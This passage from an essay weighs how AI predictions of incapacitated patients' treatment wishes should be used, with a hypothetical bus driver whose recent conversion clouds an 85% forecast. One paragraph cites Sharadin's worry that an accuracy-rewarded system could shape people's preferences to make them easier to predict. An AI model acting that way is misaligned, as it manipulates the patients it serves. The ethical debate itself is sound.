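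Using the prediction as one piece of evidence is the most flexible arrangement. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* recommends it partly because patients change. It cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences, in which most patients' preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. But the daughter has to decide how far to discount the 85%, and she may not discount it enough, especially if her father's new faith embarrasses her.

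Withholding the prediction spares her that calculation. But the model's uncertainty wouldn't trigger the rule in this case, because dozens of clear emails keep that uncertainty low. The prediction would have to be withheld under the rule about recent changes, which can also withhold useful predictions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients had a major change in their last year, such as a bereavement, a diagnosis or a conversion, and 50 of them wanted different treatment as a result. If relatives report every change, 250 patients whose wishes stayed the same lose a prediction that might have helped them. If relatives report only half, 125 of those patients lose it, and 25 of the 50 whose wishes changed still get a prediction based on their old views.

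A prediction becomes the patient's own choice only if the patient signs it. A program would draft a directive, and the patient would correct and approve it while still able, with his family's help if he wanted it. Several critics of the P4 favour something like this, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. Funer and Hempeler describe an existing proposal to tell people what share of others like them would want resuscitation at a given chance of surviving to leave hospital, to prompt their own reflection.

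A prompt can also influence the answer. Sharadin warns that rewarding a system only for accuracy does nothing to favour reporting people's preferences over shaping them into something easier to predict. This danger hardly arises once a patient is unconscious, but a healthy man who reads that most people like him refuse ventilation may sign a directive without much thought. Sharadin would rather have no predictor and far more directives. He suggests making a directive a condition of publicly subsidised care, except in emergencies. That would certainly produce more signed directives, though many people might treat them as routine paperwork.

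The evidence on advance care planning is disputed. Starke and Jox recommend thorough conversations between patients, relatives and staff as an alternative to the P4, and write that such conversations have amply proven their effectiveness. Earp and colleagues cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that results have been mixed but think better digital tools could improve them.

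If nobody knows about the bus driver's conversion, his signed refusal leaves him worse off than a prediction would, because his doctors have a stronger reason to follow it. If they do know, the law may help. In an English case from 2003, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, a young woman raised as a Jehovah's Witness had signed a refusal of blood. She later became engaged to a Muslim man and promised to convert to his faith. When she became critically ill, her father told the court about this, and the judge decided the refusal no longer stood and allowed a transfusion. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a refusal now lapses if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Joining a church might not be enough, since many Christians refuse ventilators, but the bus driver's remark to the pastor might be.

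If the bus driver's family decided without a prediction, they wouldn't be influenced by a number, and they could still read his recent messages. But they could still be influenced by what they already believe about him. His daughter has heard him argue against religion for 40 years and might think the pastor had misunderstood. Whichever arrangement a hospital chose, its staff could ask every family whether anything had recently changed for the patient and who else the patient had been talking to. The second question would matter more for the bus driver, because his daughter knew about the church but had never heard what he told the pastor.
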